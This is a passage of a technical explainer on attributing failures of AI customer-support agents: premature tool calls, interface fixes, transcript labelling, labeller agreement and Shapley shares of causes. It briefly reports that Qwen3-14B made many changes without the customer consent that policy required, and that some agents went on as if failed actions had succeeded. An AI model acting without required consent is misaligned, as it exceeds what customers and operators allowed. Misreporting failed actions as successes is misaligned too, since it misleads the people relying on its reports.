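The 42-point gap for gpt-5.4 is only a rough estimate of its execution errors. A base conversation averages between three and four turns, and a call in any of them counts, so nearly every model scores close to 100%. The gap therefore includes conversations in which the agent made a call in one turn but stopped to ask permission in another, which counts as a failure in the scripted tests. Whenever a model ended a turn without a further call, Zhao and colleagues showed it a summary of what it had done and told it to make another call if anything was unfinished. This lowered gpt-5.4's accuracy on base items by only 0.5 points, so stopping too soon probably explains little of its gap. The same prompt raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 11.5 points but lowered that of ToolACE-2-8B, another small model, by 21 points, because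 it led that model to make harmful extra calls.

### Blocking calls that come too early

Zhao and colleagues tried two other interventions on the items with something missing. Both use a program that flags a call if it names a withheld operation or contains a value nobody gave the agent.

- **Retry** removes the first flagged call in the conversation, whichever turn it occurs in, and tells the model to answer again without calling anything.
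- **Bypass** acts only in the turn where something is missing. It replaces the flagged call with a fixed message that the agent can't proceed, and the model doesn't answer again.

| Change in accuracy, in points | Missing argument, retry | Missing argument, bypass | Missing function, retry | Missing function, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | −30.0 | +10.5 | −11.0 | +4.5 |
| xLAM-2-8b | −8.5 | +6.5 | −6.5 | +8.5 |
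| ToolACE-2-8B | −5.0 | +13.0 | −15.5 | +6.0 |

Across six models and both categories, retry lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 cases, although it made the models refuse more often when a function was missing. Bypass raised accuracy in 11 cases and left it unchanged in the other. The likely reason is timing, since among the five open models, at most half of the retries happened in the turn where something was missing. The rest blocked calls in turns that needed one. Because retry and bypass differ in timing as well as in whether the model answers again, the comparison can't show that asking a model to reconsider is harmful in itself.

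Bypass is more useful for attribution than as a product feature, since it needs the answer key to locate the missing piece. Blocking premature calls raised gpt-5.4's pass rate on missing-argument items from 41.5% to 52%, which suggests that those calls caused about 18% of its failures on those items.

A model can make a premature call even after identifying the missing value in its reasoning. In *StateAlign* (2026), four models identified the missing value in about 95% of their reasoning traces. Training a model to connect the gaps it identified with its next action made it better at asking for clarification. Reminding an agent to look for gaps would be the wrong fix if it had already identified that the colour was missing.

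### How far to trust the recall figures

A program recognizes calls by their format but questions, refusals and confirmations by typical phrases, so it can miss ones that are worded unusually. It counts a message that contains both a call and a question as a call. When Zhao and colleagues rechecked four models and credited the question instead, recall on missing-argument items rose by 1.5–4.5 points.

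Counting any turn also makes the agents look better than they are. When Zhao and colleagues counted only the turn in which the argument was missing, recall fell from 84% to 66% for Qwen3-8B and from 19.5% to 15.5% for xLAM-2-8b. The contrast between the two models remained. An audit of 200 cases supported the main findings. Agreement between its two raters was 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but both were copies of Claude Opus 4.7. This shows that the model's labels are consistent, but both copies could still make the same errors.

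Recall is harder to interpret on tau²-bench. There, xLAM-2-8b asked a question in all 36 tasks where the customer was withholding information, compared with 19.5% in the Berkeley tests. This may not be a real improvement, because an agent in a live conversation has many reasons to ask something, such as needing the customer's email address, and any question may count. The same model had a recall of 0% on the 43 airline tasks that required calls, but passed 16 of them. Recall here required an exact match with the reference calls, and all 16 tasks involved only lookups, so doing the lookups in a different order still left the database in the correct state.

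The scoring in tau²-bench doesn't check whether the agent got the consent that the policy requires before each change. Zhao and colleagues had gpt-5.4 judge whether it had for each change. By its judgement, Qwen3-14B got consent for 28.8% of its changes in the airline domain, yet 36.4% of its changes were in passing runs, so at least some changes made without consent were in passing runs. The closed models got consent for 89–100% of theirs. The figure for gpt-5.4, which judged its own changes, was 100%.

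### Right notes, wrong answer

In the growing-help test, some runs fail even when the agent has the whole plan, because it loses track of the situation. *From State to Action* (2026) describes a common form of this failure, in which a model responds sensibly to the latest message but doesn't carry an earlier condition into its next call. For example, a customer says "medium" in the second turn and asks about delivery times in the fourth, and the agent answers the question but orders a large.

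*Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (Kawada, 2026) tests whether such errors come from keeping a faulty list of a problem's conditions or from ignoring a correct one. The 816 problems involve scheduling events, seating guests or solving logic grids, and each turn adds one to three conditions, such as "Bob is not on Tuesday". The system keeps a list of the conditions so far. After each answer, a logic program checks whether the list is consistent and whether the answer satisfies it. If either check fails, the model gets feedback and up to two more attempts.

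Feedback raised the accuracy of four open models by 1.8 to 15.0 points over the best alternative method. In 98–100% of the remaining errors, the answer broke a condition on a list that was itself consistent. Kawada concludes that models rarely contradict themselves but often forget what they have accepted. Checking only the list would have missed nearly all of these errors, so the system has to compare the answer with the list.

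The 98–100% figure is less surprising given that Kawada built the problems so that the conditions never conflict. The list could become inconsistent only if the system recorded a condition wrongly. The wrong answers could come from forgetting or from the problems getting harder. Accuracy for gpt-oss-120b fell from 93% in the first turn to 40% in the tenth, but a tenth-turn problem has many more conditions and would be harder even in a single message. A control that presents all the conditions at once would separate the two explanations.

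In business tasks, the trouble often starts when a call fails. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) sorted the failed runs of several models by what the records showed:

| What the record showed | Average share of failures |
|---|---|
| The agent didn't recover from an error or an unsuccessful lookup | 79.9% |
| A change went through but left the wrong result | 10.3% |
| The agent left the user with an incomplete or contradictory reply | 7.0% |
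| The agent found what it needed but never made the change | 2.9% |

Some agents carried on as if a failed action had succeeded. The paper calls these categories observable signs rather than causes. An unrecovered error could begin with a wrong argument or an unhelpful error message. To measure unfinished work more directly, a tester can count the turns in which the agent makes some but not all of the required calls, as *StateAlign* does.

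### Changing the interface and nothing else

Sometimes even a highly skilled agent can't know how to recover. Suppose it calls `exchange_item` correctly but sees only a timeout. The shop may have recorded the exchange and the reply got lost, in which case trying again may ship two blue jackets. Or the call may never have reached the shop, and the customer gets nothing unless the agent tries again. The agent sees the same message in both cases, so it has to guess.

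Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, measured how much the interface contributes to such failures. In each comparison, Wang kept the task, database, fault and model the same and changed only the information and guarantees that came with the operations. When a reply is lost, the better interface recognizes a repeated request and carries it out only once. If the reply is misleading, the interface lets the agent check the actual state of the database.

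| Fault | Interface change | Average effect across three models |
|---|---|---|
| The reply is lost after the change goes through | Repeated requests take effect once | Duplicate changes down 56.9 points |
| The record or the agent's permission has changed in the meantime | The operation checks before making the change | Unsafe changes down 50.0 points |
| The reply reports the wrong outcome | The agent can check the real outcome | Wrong final claims down 27.8 points |

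The models were Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. The ability to check outcomes cut wrong claims by 35.4 points for Qwen and 47.9 for DeepSeek but made no difference for GPT, which was already cautious about declaring success. Two other changes, which let an agent resume an interrupted call or recover lost progress, raised recovery by 100 points in every model. The tests created the exact fault that each of these changes was meant to repair, so the gains show little more than that the changes work.

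Wang's figures don't show how often such faults happen, because the faults were deliberate and most of the environments were artificial. A smaller test with a real database gave a similar result, with nine duplicate changes under the weaker interface and none under the better one. For attribution, the experiment adds a check to the growing-help test. If the agent fails with the whole plan supplied, the tester can keep the plan and improve the interface. If the failure then disappears, it is still an execution failure by the working definition, but the developer is responsible for it.

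Song and colleagues tested broader changes of this kind on five benchmarks, including the tau-bench shop and airline. They showed agents more of the surrounding data, combined calls that usually occur together, and moved comparisons and rule checks from the model into software. Average success rose by 6.7–12.5% across GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3 on tasks the researchers hadn't used to design the changes.

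### Keeping an explicit record of the situation

A written record may help when the agent has all the information it needs but loses track of it. *Intent-Driven Situation Tracking for User-Centric Multi-Turn Agents* (Tao, Tao and Wang, 2026) describes a record with two parts. A program fills one part with facts copied from the results of calls, such as order 4471 containing a black jacket in medium. The agent maintains the other part, a list of what the customer wants, what is still unknown and which conditions apply. When a new fact breaks a condition, the program marks the affected request as blocked. The agent sees the updated record at every turn.

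On the original tau-bench, this raised success for all eight models tested, by an average of about 3 percentage points on shop tasks and 4 on airline tasks. GPT-5.5's success rate on shop tasks rose from 77.5% to 80.5%, and the share it passed in all four runs rose from 46% to 51%. A three-point gain for one model could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain gains for all eight models in both domains.

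With GPT-4.1, average success in the two domains was 67.0% with the full record, 65.5% without the agent's list, 64.8% without the facts and 63.9% with no record. The exact facts therefore contributed slightly more than the list. Losing such facts may also explain why periodic summaries cut GPT-5.5's success in the shop from 77.5% to 52.0% in the same tests. A summary can drop an item number that the agent needs later.

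Different models benefit from different kinds of record. In the TurnFlow experiments, the three repairs made almost no difference on average, but Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-Plus improved by 3.6% when reminded to track the user's situation and DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved by 4.7% when it checked its own answer. Those agents had no database from which a program could copy reliable facts.

Tao and colleagues also labelled the errors in runs from tau-bench and VitaBench. With the record, the share of runs in which the agent overlooked a known fact fell from 14% to 8%, and errors over missing information fell from 8% to 5%. Rule violations stayed between 5% and 8% with every method. Complete notes won't stop an agent from misapplying an exchange policy it misunderstands, so a shop with that problem would do better to have `exchange_item` reject any exchange that breaks the rules.

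## Labelling the cause of failure from transcripts

Every test so far reruns a task with one thing changed. A shop with a log of real conversations usually can't do that, because the customer has left, the stock has changed, and rerunning an exchange would ship a second jacket. Instead, a person or a language model has to read the transcripts and judge the cause of each failure.

### A labelling procedure

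The labeller needs everything the agent received, including the policy and the descriptions of the operations as they stood that day. If the shop has since rewritten "sends an item back", someone who sees only the new text can't recognize a similar-instruction failure. With a full transcript, the procedure has six steps:

1. Compare the final record with what the customer wanted and write down the difference.
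2. Mark every error the agent made, with its step number.
3. Cross out the errors that the agent later repaired and those that nothing later depended on. The earliest one left is the step to label.
4. List the information the agent had at that step, or could have looked up.
5. Choose a label from the table below, starting at the top and stopping at the first row that fits.
6. Quote the wrong action and the passage that shows it was wrong. For a vague request, quote the vague phrase and name the missing fact.

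| What the labeller finds | Label |
|---|---|
| A system was down, a call returned a false result, or the answer key or simulated user was wrong | Grader or environment |
| The transcript lacks something needed to decide, such as the descriptions or the result of a call | Unclear |
| The request was vague, and the descriptions or policy rules also fitted more than one operation | Several |
| The request was vague or incomplete, and nothing the agent could look up settled it | Wording |
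| The request was clear, but the agent chose wrongly between operations whose descriptions or rules both fitted | Similar instructions |
| The request was clear and the instructions pointed to one operation | Execution |

When a vague request causes a failure, the labeller should mark the first step where the agent acted on a guess, because the vague message itself isn't an error by the agent. The labeller should also note whether the agent could have asked for clarification.

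In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) labelled 170 failed runs by hand in much the same way. They first marked all the errors in a run, then chose the earliest one from which the agent never recovered. Labelling took about 20 minutes per tau-bench run and 62.5 hours in all.

Crossing out the repaired errors matters because failed runs contain many of them. For *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked every error in 50 failed runs from several benchmarks and found 381, or more than seven per run. Only one error in each run was critical. The agents later repaired 62% of the other 331, and another 7% stayed uncorrected but did no harm. A labeller who blamed the first visible mistake in each run would therefore often have been wrong.

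### One labelled transcript

In this invented run, the operations have distinct descriptions, and the customer ends up with a blue jacket in large.

| Step | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer asks to swap the black jacket in order 4471 for a blue one | |
| 2 | The agent looks up order 4417, and the shop's system finds no such order | Wrong order number, repaired in step 3 |
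| 3 | The agent looks up order 4471, which contains item 1108, black, medium | |
| 4 | The agent looks up the blue jacket and finds 1124 in medium and 1125 in large | |
| 5 | The agent asks for the size, and the customer answers "same as before" | |
| 6 | The agent calls `exchange_item` with 4471, 1108 and 1125 | Wrong item number, never repaired |
| 7 | The agent tells the customer that a medium is on its way | False statement, caused by step 6 |

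The label for step 6 is "execution". The evidence is that the agent made the call with 1125 after its lookups had shown that the black jacket was a medium (step 3) and that the blue medium was 1124 (step 4). A hasty reader might record a wording failure because the customer's "same as before" looks vague, but the agent already had the information it needed to interpret the phrase.

The same call could get a different label if the rest of the log were different. If the customer also had an older order for the same jacket in large, "same as before" could mean either size, and the label would be "wording". If the result of step 4 were missing from the log, the labeller couldn't tell whether the agent had misread the stock list or the list was wrong, so the label would be "unclear".

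### AgentRx's categories and the three causes

Barke and colleagues derived nine categories of failure from the transcripts. Their runs included 39 failures by OpenAI's GPT-4o in the tau-bench shop. The numbers below are calculated from the percentages they report.

| AgentRx category | Failures in the tau-bench shop | Cause in the terms used here |
|---|---|---|
| Under-specified user intent | 13 | Usually wording |
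| Intent–plan misalignment (the agent misread the goal) | 6 | Wording, similar instructions or execution |
| Instruction or plan adherence failure | 8 | Execution, or similar instructions if two rules overlapped |
| Misinterpretation of tool output | 8 | Execution |
| Invention of new information | 1 | Execution, or wording if the invention filled a gap in the request |
| Invalid invocation (a malformed call) | 0 | Execution |
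| Intent not supported (no operation can do it) | 2 | None of the three |
| Guardrails triggered (a safety rule or website blocked the agent) | 0 | None of the three |
| System failure | 1 | None of the three |

On this mapping, 13 failures probably came from wording, eight came from execution errors, and three had some other cause. The remaining 15 could fit more than one cause. AgentRx has no category for similar instructions, so if an agent refunded a jacket because two descriptions shared a phrase, the failure would probably be labelled as a misread goal or a broken instruction. To separate the three causes, a labeller has to go back to those transcripts and check the descriptions.

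Even the first row needs care. One check for under-specified intent is whether the missing fact was absent from everything the agent had seen up to that step. An item number the agent never looked up would pass that check, though skipping a lookup is an execution error. The simulated customer may also have withheld facts it should have given. Seshadri and colleagues blamed the simulated customer for 40% of GPT-4o's failures on other tasks from the same shop. Attributing a third of failures to under-specified requests is therefore plausible, but that share doesn't measure how vague real customers are.

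AgentRx is also a program that tries to produce these labels automatically. It turns the policy, the format of each operation and the results so far into rules, then checks each step against them. In one run, the agent reported 11 available T-shirt options. The program recounted them from the product data and flagged the mismatch. After these checks, a language model reads the transcript and the list of broken rules, then picks the critical step and its category.

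With GPT-5 as the judge, the list of broken rules raised the share of correct categories on the tau-bench failures from 31% to 47%, and the share of correct steps from 30% to 43%. The 47% and 43% come from different versions of the program. A cheaper version that writes all its rules at once cost about 18 cents per transcript, compared with 5 cents for the judge alone.

The judge did far worse on unclear requests than it did on average. In a breakdown by category, it recognized every misread result once it had the list, but it never recognized under-specified intent, with or without the list. Barke and colleagues put a third of the failures in that category, which covers missing information. A likely reason for the difference is that a misread result contradicts something in the transcript, whereas a missing fact does not.

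### How often language models find the right step

Most research on automatic labelling tests whether a language model can identify the step where a run went wrong and, in multi-agent systems, the agent responsible. This is a narrower aim than naming the cause of the failure.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) started this line of work with Who&When, a set of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures, which came from tasks such as researching a question on the web. Among the methods tested, the best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent but only 14.2% for finding the exact step, and some methods did worse than guessing.

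Zhang and colleagues call an error decisive if correcting it, and then doing everything afterwards properly, would turn the failure into a success. They count the earliest such error as the right step. This resembles the repair-based definition of a cause, but the experts imagined the repair instead of running it. Because the definition assumes that everything afterwards goes right, it can also wrongly pick out a mistake the agent had already repaired. In the jacket run, correcting the order number in step 2 and then doing everything properly would lead to the right jacket, so the error in step 2 counts as decisive even though it did no harm.

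Barke and colleagues found a case like this in the dataset. The label attributed the failure to a web-browsing agent that couldn't open some documents in step 3, but the system recovered by passing the job to a file-reading agent. The error it didn't recover from came later, when that agent tried to open a file that didn't exist.

Incomplete logs may explain part of the low scores. The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not everything it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that developers couldn't reliably attribute at least 21% of those failures from such logs. They built a new dataset, TraceElephant, with 220 failures from three systems and the full input to every step. The same labelling program found the exact step in 30% of cases with the full record and in 17% with the outputs alone. It found the responsible agent in 66% and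 54% of cases, respectively. In these tests, the program also had the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, it found the exact step in 26% of cases with the full record.

TraceElephant also has its own rule, which is to blame the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. Suppose a second agent in the jacket shop had to check every item number before shipping, and it approved 1125. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker, because the mistake in step 6 could still be corrected until then.

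Later programs break the search into stages. Without looking at the intermediate steps, *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) first works out how the task should have gone. It then traces which steps introduced an error and which only inherited one, and assesses whether correcting each suspected step would have made the run succeed. Qi and colleagues' TrajDebug tracks whether the agent repaired each error and whether the error affected the outcome. It must also quote both the mistake and the text it conflicts with. Without this way of detecting errors, its exact-step accuracy on tau²-bench runs fell from 52.8% to 46.3%.

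| Failures | Study | Responsible agent found | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, all 184 | Zhang and colleagues | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, 126 from automatically assembled teams | Rafi and colleagues | 68.0% | 46.0% |
| Who&When, 58 from a hand-built team | Rafi and colleagues | 73.0% | 29.1% |
| TraceElephant, 220 with full inputs | Chen and colleagues | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TrajErrBench, 400 from tau²-bench | Qi and colleagues | Not measured | 52.8% |
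| TrajErrBench, 86 long coding tasks | Qi and colleagues | Not measured | 24.4% |

The results in the table are hard to compare across studies. Who&When is the only dataset that two different studies used, and the two FALAT figures on it each come from the best of three underlying models. Run length also varies, from at most ten steps for the automatically assembled teams to an average of 120 for the coding tasks, and longer runs contain more steps that could be wrongly picked. On the hand-built team's runs, FALAT picked a step within five of the correct one up to 53% of the time, which would still save a human reader some work.

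The tau²-bench row is the most relevant to a shop. TrajDebug named the right step about half the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did nearly as well, at 52.5%, with a plain prompt to read the transcript and name the step. TrajDebug ran on a weaker model, Qwen3-235B, which scored 42.8% on its own, so the staged search made up for the difference. Stronger models aren't always better at this, since GPT-5.4 scored only 41.5%.

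Early mistakes can be especially hard to find. For one of the three systems in TraceElephant, exact-step accuracy was 8% for errors in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last third. The other two systems showed no such trend. If the pattern holds for support agents, failures caused by vague requests or similar instructions would be harder to find than other failures, because the vague request or shared description is present from the start of the run.

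An imperfect diagnosis might still help an agent. Qi and colleagues turned TrajDebug's findings into advice and gave it to the agent GLM-5.1, which then retried the tasks it had failed. Success in the tau²-bench shop rose from 84% to 96%. But advice from a model given a plain prompt to find the error and write advice raised success to 94%, only about two tasks fewer. They also didn't test retries without advice, so it is unclear how many tasks would have passed anyway. In a fairer test, they took advice from a third of the tasks and used it on the rest. Success on those remaining tasks rose by about six points in both the shop (five tasks) and the airline (two tasks).

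### When several labels are defensible

All these scores assume that a single step caused each failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) disputes this with a dataset called MP-Bench. Three experts independently read 289 logs and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure, giving a reason and a better action for each. Of the marked steps, all three experts marked 16%, two marked 28%, and only one marked 56%.

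Experts can disagree because they have different ideas of how the task should have gone. If an agent writes code to answer a question when it could have looked up the answer on the web, one expert may call the first line of code the mistake, while another finds the approach reasonable and blames a later bug. In the jacket run, one labeller could blame the wrong item number and another could blame the agent for not reading the details back to the customer, who would have objected to the large size. Both explanations are correct, and they suggest different fixes.

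MP-Bench therefore ranks the steps by how many experts marked them and scores a model from 0 to 1 on how closely its ranking matches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on runs from a hand-built system and 0.79 on shorter runs from automatically assembled teams. Random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31 respectively. According to In and colleagues, models only seemed bad at attribution because earlier tests accepted a single answer.

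That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A ranking score and an exact-step score measure different things, so a better result on one can't explain a poor result on the other. The experts could also mark as many steps as they liked. If one of them was stricter, many steps would have only one vote even if all three agreed on the most important step.

Labellers may disagree less on shop tasks, because these have a written policy and a single correct end state. In TrajErrBench, three annotators agreed on the critical step of tau²-bench runs far more often than chance, and at least two chose the same step in 98% of runs. Still, a labeller should be able to record a second explanation. If two readers give different causes and both can quote evidence, the label should be "several", with both repairs listed for testing. Forcing them to agree on one cause would leave out a repair that might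 work.

### Why agreement isn't accuracy

Studies usually support their labels by reporting how well the labellers agreed. The common measure is kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people each label 70% of a shop's failures as execution, 20% as wording and 10% as similar instructions. If they chose at random in those proportions, they would agree 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of the time. If they actually agree 90% of the time, kappa is (0.90 − 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.54), or about 0.78.

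Barke and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.89 on 30 runs. Qi and colleagues report 0.91 for the critical step in tau²-bench runs and 0.67 for the coding tasks. Chen and colleagues, using a related measure, report 0.64 for the step, calculated before the labellers discussed uncertain cases. These figures show that people applied the same rules similarly, but not that the rules led them to the true cause. For example, two labellers who must record "wording" whenever the customer's message is vague will agree on the refunded jacket, even if the shared phrase "sends an item back" caused the refund.

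Discussion has the same limitation. The experts who labelled Who&When were unsure about 15–30% of their own labels, then talked until everyone was persuaded. The final labels show no disagreement, although some cases may be as uncertain as before.

*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) runs a language model several times and uses the majority answer to judge whether an agent reached its goals. Taking the majority removes some random variation, but it can't correct an error that the model makes every time. Disagreements between runs are still useful because they show which transcripts a person should read first.

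### Planting known faults

To measure accuracy, the tester needs failures whose cause is already known. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) took successful runs and added one of ten types of fault to each, such as ignoring an instruction, repeating a step or stopping too early. They kept a run only if the fault made the task fail, and people checked each one by hand. The resulting dataset, AgentErrata, has 303 runs. Because the original runs had succeeded, few other mistakes could explain the failures.

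When GPT-4o or GPT-5.1 read the whole transcript at once, they found the exact step where the fault occurred in only 2–4% of the runs. They named the type of fault correctly in about 20%, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten roughly equally common types. Bi and colleagues' program, AgentScope, checks for each type of fault separately before choosing one. It found the exact step in 28–35% of the runs and the type in 42–46%, depending on the model and on whether it had the task's solution.

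Labelling the cause is hard partly because a single fault can begin at one step, become visible at another and decide the outcome at a third. The labels in Who&When usually mark the step where the fault begins, but AgentScope with GPT-5.1 often chose a later step in the same chain of events. An exact-step score gives no credit for that choice, though a developer might make the same repair either way.

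Planted faults can be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, and AgentErrata's ten types don't include a vague request or two similar descriptions. A shop can make its own test set with the four-condition design. The tester chooses tasks that the agent nearly always completes with a clear request and distinct instructions, then introduces one fault:

- For wording, the customer opens with "sort out the jacket".
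- For similar instructions, both descriptions become "sends an item back".
- For execution, the tester changes 1124 to 1125 in the agent's call and lets the run continue.

If the agent passes 98% of runs without the fault and 50% with the vague request, the vague wording caused about 48 of every 50 failures in the runs with that request. The labeller then reads the failed transcripts in random order, without knowing which fault each contains. With 50 transcripts per cause, the labeller's measured accuracy for each cause has a margin of error of at most about ±14 percentage points. The tester should report accuracy for each cause separately, because an average would have hidden AgentRx's failure to recognize under-specified requests.

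### What labels miss without reruns

Labels let researchers study far more failures than they could rerun. *TRACE*, presented by Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examines around 10,000 transcripts from seven models on four benchmarks, including tau²-bench and the Berkeley leaderboard. It sorts failures into three groups: planning and acting, monitoring progress, and evaluating the outcome. It then links each type of failure to abilities such as tracking the state of a task, correcting mistakes and following policy. Some patterns of failure recurred across benchmarks and model families, and the paper attributes them to weaknesses in the agents.

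This is useful to a company that trains models, and the researchers call for training with feedback on each step. But the categories describe only what the agent lacked. Presumably, an agent that acts on "sort out the jacket" would count as not proactive enough, and one that confuses two identical descriptions would count as a poor planner. The shop could fix the second problem by editing one sentence, but it wouldn't learn that from the category.

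A vague message at the start of a failed run may have had no effect on the outcome, and more careful categories wouldn't solve that problem. A simple check is to label the requests in successful runs too. If 30% of failed conversations and 30% of successful ones began with a vague request, vagueness probably wasn't causing many failures. If the figures were 30% and 5%, vagueness would be a much more likely cause, though customers with complicated problems might both write vaguely and be harder to help.

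Similarly, the shop can learn from the label "several" that the request and the descriptions were both faulty, but not whether fixing only one would have prevented the failure.

Reruns can settle some of these cases, but the published scores don't show how much they help. When Chen and colleagues let their program replay parts of a failed run, exact-step accuracy rose only from 30.3% to 33.3%. They measured accuracy against labels that people had assigned by reading transcripts, so if a replay had led the program to correct a mistaken label, its answer would have been scored as wrong.

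A shop can get around this by rebuilding a sample of its labelled failures in a simulated copy of the store. For each failure, the tester restores the original order and stock, gives a simulated user the customer's goal, and runs the conversation many times with and without the fix the label implies. If most of the conversations labelled "wording" succeed when the requests are clearer, the labels are a reasonable guide to the rest of the log.

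## Calculating each cause's share and what it says about reliability

Reruns and labels show why particular failures happened. To decide what to fix first, a shop also needs to know what share of all failures each cause explains, which it can calculate from the four test conditions.

Suppose a tester builds 200 tasks like the jacket exchange and runs the agent five times on each task in each condition, for a total of 4,000 runs. The success rates below are invented.

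| Condition | Success |
|---|---|
| Clear request, distinct instructions (the clean condition) | 90% |
| Vague request, distinct instructions | 78% |
| Clear request, similar instructions | 82% |
| Vague request, similar instructions | 60% |

### Dividing the forty lost points

With both faults present, the agent fails in 40% of runs. The other three conditions divide those 40 percentage points into four parts:

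- Ten points have nothing to do with either fault, because the agent also fails in 10% of runs in the clean condition.
- Twelve points come from the vague request alone, which lowers success from 90% to 78%.
- Eight points come from the similar instructions alone, which lower it from 90% to 82%.
- Ten points come from the combination. If the two losses simply added up, success would fall by 20 points to 70%, but it falls to 60%.

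Starting from a 60% success rate, the shop gains 22 points by making the request clear and 18 by making the descriptions distinct. Doing both gains 30 points, not the combined 40, because either repair alone recovers the same ten points.

To get shares that add up, the tester can use the Shapley value, averaging each repair's gain before and after the other repair:

wording = (22 + 12) ÷ 2 = 17 points

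similar instructions = (18 + 8) ÷ 2 = 13 points

With two faults, this splits the loss from their combination equally between them. The shares don't predict the effect of fixing only one fault. If every customer stayed vague and the shop rewrote only the descriptions, it would recover 18 points, not the 13 assigned to the descriptions.

The combination can also be negative. If success with both faults had been 74%, the two together would have lowered it by 16 points, four fewer than the sum of their separate reductions, and the Shapley shares would have been 10 and 6 points. A negative combination occurs when either fault alone is enough to make a task fail, so the task succeeds only if both are repaired. The combination may be positive for some tasks and negative for others, so an overall value near zero doesn't prove that the faults never interact.

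In the clean condition, the agent still fails 10% of the time. Success rises from 90% to 94% when the tester names the right operation, so four of those ten percentage points were errors in choosing the operation that were not caused by similar descriptions. The agent may have misread the policy, for example. Only the other six points fit the working definition of an execution failure.

| Cause | Points | Share of the failures |
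|---|---|---|
| Wording | 17 | 42.5% |
| Similar instructions | 13 | 32.5% |
| Other errors in choosing the operation | 4 | 10% |
| Execution | 6 | 15% |

If an audit finds critical errors by the simulated user in 2% of clean conversations, those errors could account for two of the six percentage points attributed to execution errors.

### How certain the shares are

The agent attempts the same 200 tasks in every condition, so the tester can compare each task with itself. If the agent passes a task in all five runs with a clear request and in three of five with a vague one, the difference for that task is 0.4. The average of the 200 differences is the wording effect, 0.12, and their standard deviation gives the margin of error:

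95% margin = 1.96 × standard deviation of the task differences ÷ √(number of tasks)

If the standard deviation is 0.35, the wording effect is 12 points, give or take about 5. The combination is less certain because it depends on all four success rates, each with its own random variation. If its standard deviation is 0.5, the estimate is 10 points, give or take about 7, so it could be anywhere from 3 to 17 points. Narrowing that margin to 5 points would take about 385 tasks.

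The tester can calculate the Shapley shares task by task and use the same formula. Resampling is easier for percentages of all failures. A program draws 200 tasks at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recalculates every share. It repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results for each share is the interval.

It is tempting to treat the 1,000 runs in each condition as 1,000 separate pieces of evidence. That would give a margin of only 3.2 points for the wording effect. But five runs of one task share whatever makes that task easy or hard, so they say little about how the agent would do on other tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty:

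variance of the average success = (variance between tasks + variance within a task ÷ runs per task) ÷ number of tasks

Running each task more often reduces only the second term. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and found an average success rate of 48%. The standard error was 7.3 percentage points when they kept the runs grouped by task and 2.5 when they wrongly treated all 400 runs as independent.

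The same reasoning applies to differences between conditions. Even with unlimited runs of the 200 tasks, the margin on the wording effect couldn't fall below about 3.7 points. Doubling the tasks and keeping five runs of each would bring it down to 3.4.

Testers can measure performance on these 200 tasks as precisely as they like by running them more often. But most shops want to know how the agent will perform with future customers, so the tasks have to represent what those customers will ask. Fifty jacket exchanges that differ only in colour are closer to one task than to fifty. Milletarì and Kundu warn that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

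*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, November 2026) tested 12 models on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting emails and saved web pages. Each model worked through up to five harnesses, the software that lets a model read files and take actions. It attempted every task three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 53,100 runs across all models.

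GPT-6 Astra failed a safety requirement in 9.4% of its 4,500 runs and Gemini 4 Carbon in 20.6% of its 4,500, a difference of 11.2 points. If the runs were independent, the margin of error on that difference would be about 1.5 points. Koc and colleagues resampled tasks and got a range of 6.4 to 16.1 points, a margin of about 5. The margin is wider because all the runs covered the same 100 tasks.

### Why the shares depend on the test

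The tester decided how vague to make the requests and how similar to make the descriptions. If the requests had been clearer and the descriptions more distinct, the agent would have lost fewer points to vagueness and similarity, and execution errors would have made up a larger share of the failures without becoming more common. The shares therefore describe the agent's failures only on that test.

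Real results show the same dependence. Koc and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in ShellBench scores came from the choice of model and how much from the harness. Across the 11 models tested in every harness, the model accounted for 95.7% and the harness for 0.4%. Among the five best models, the figures were 65.6% and 16.5%. The harnesses were the same in both calculations, but their share grew about fortyfold because the top models' scores were closer together.

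How often a fault occurs matters as much as how severe it is. In the test condition with both faults, every customer was vague. If only one in five of the shop's real customers were vague, and the shop's descriptions were as similar as those in the test, the success rate would be 0.8 × 82% + 0.2 × 60% = 77.6%.

| Cause | Points lost if every customer is vague | Points lost if one in five is vague |
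|---|---|---|
| Wording | 17.0 (42.5%) | 3.4 (15%) |
| Similar instructions | 13.0 (32.5%) | 9.0 (40%) |
| Neither | 10.0 (25%) | 10.0 (45%) |

Vague wording drops from the largest cause of failure to the smallest. Rewriting the descriptions would raise the shop's success rate by 10 points, to 87.6%, while making every request clear, if that were possible, would raise it by only 4.4 points. The shop can estimate the share of vague requests by reading a random sample of its conversations, including the successful ones. It should also check that real vague messages are about as vague as the ones in the test.

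### Succeeding every time

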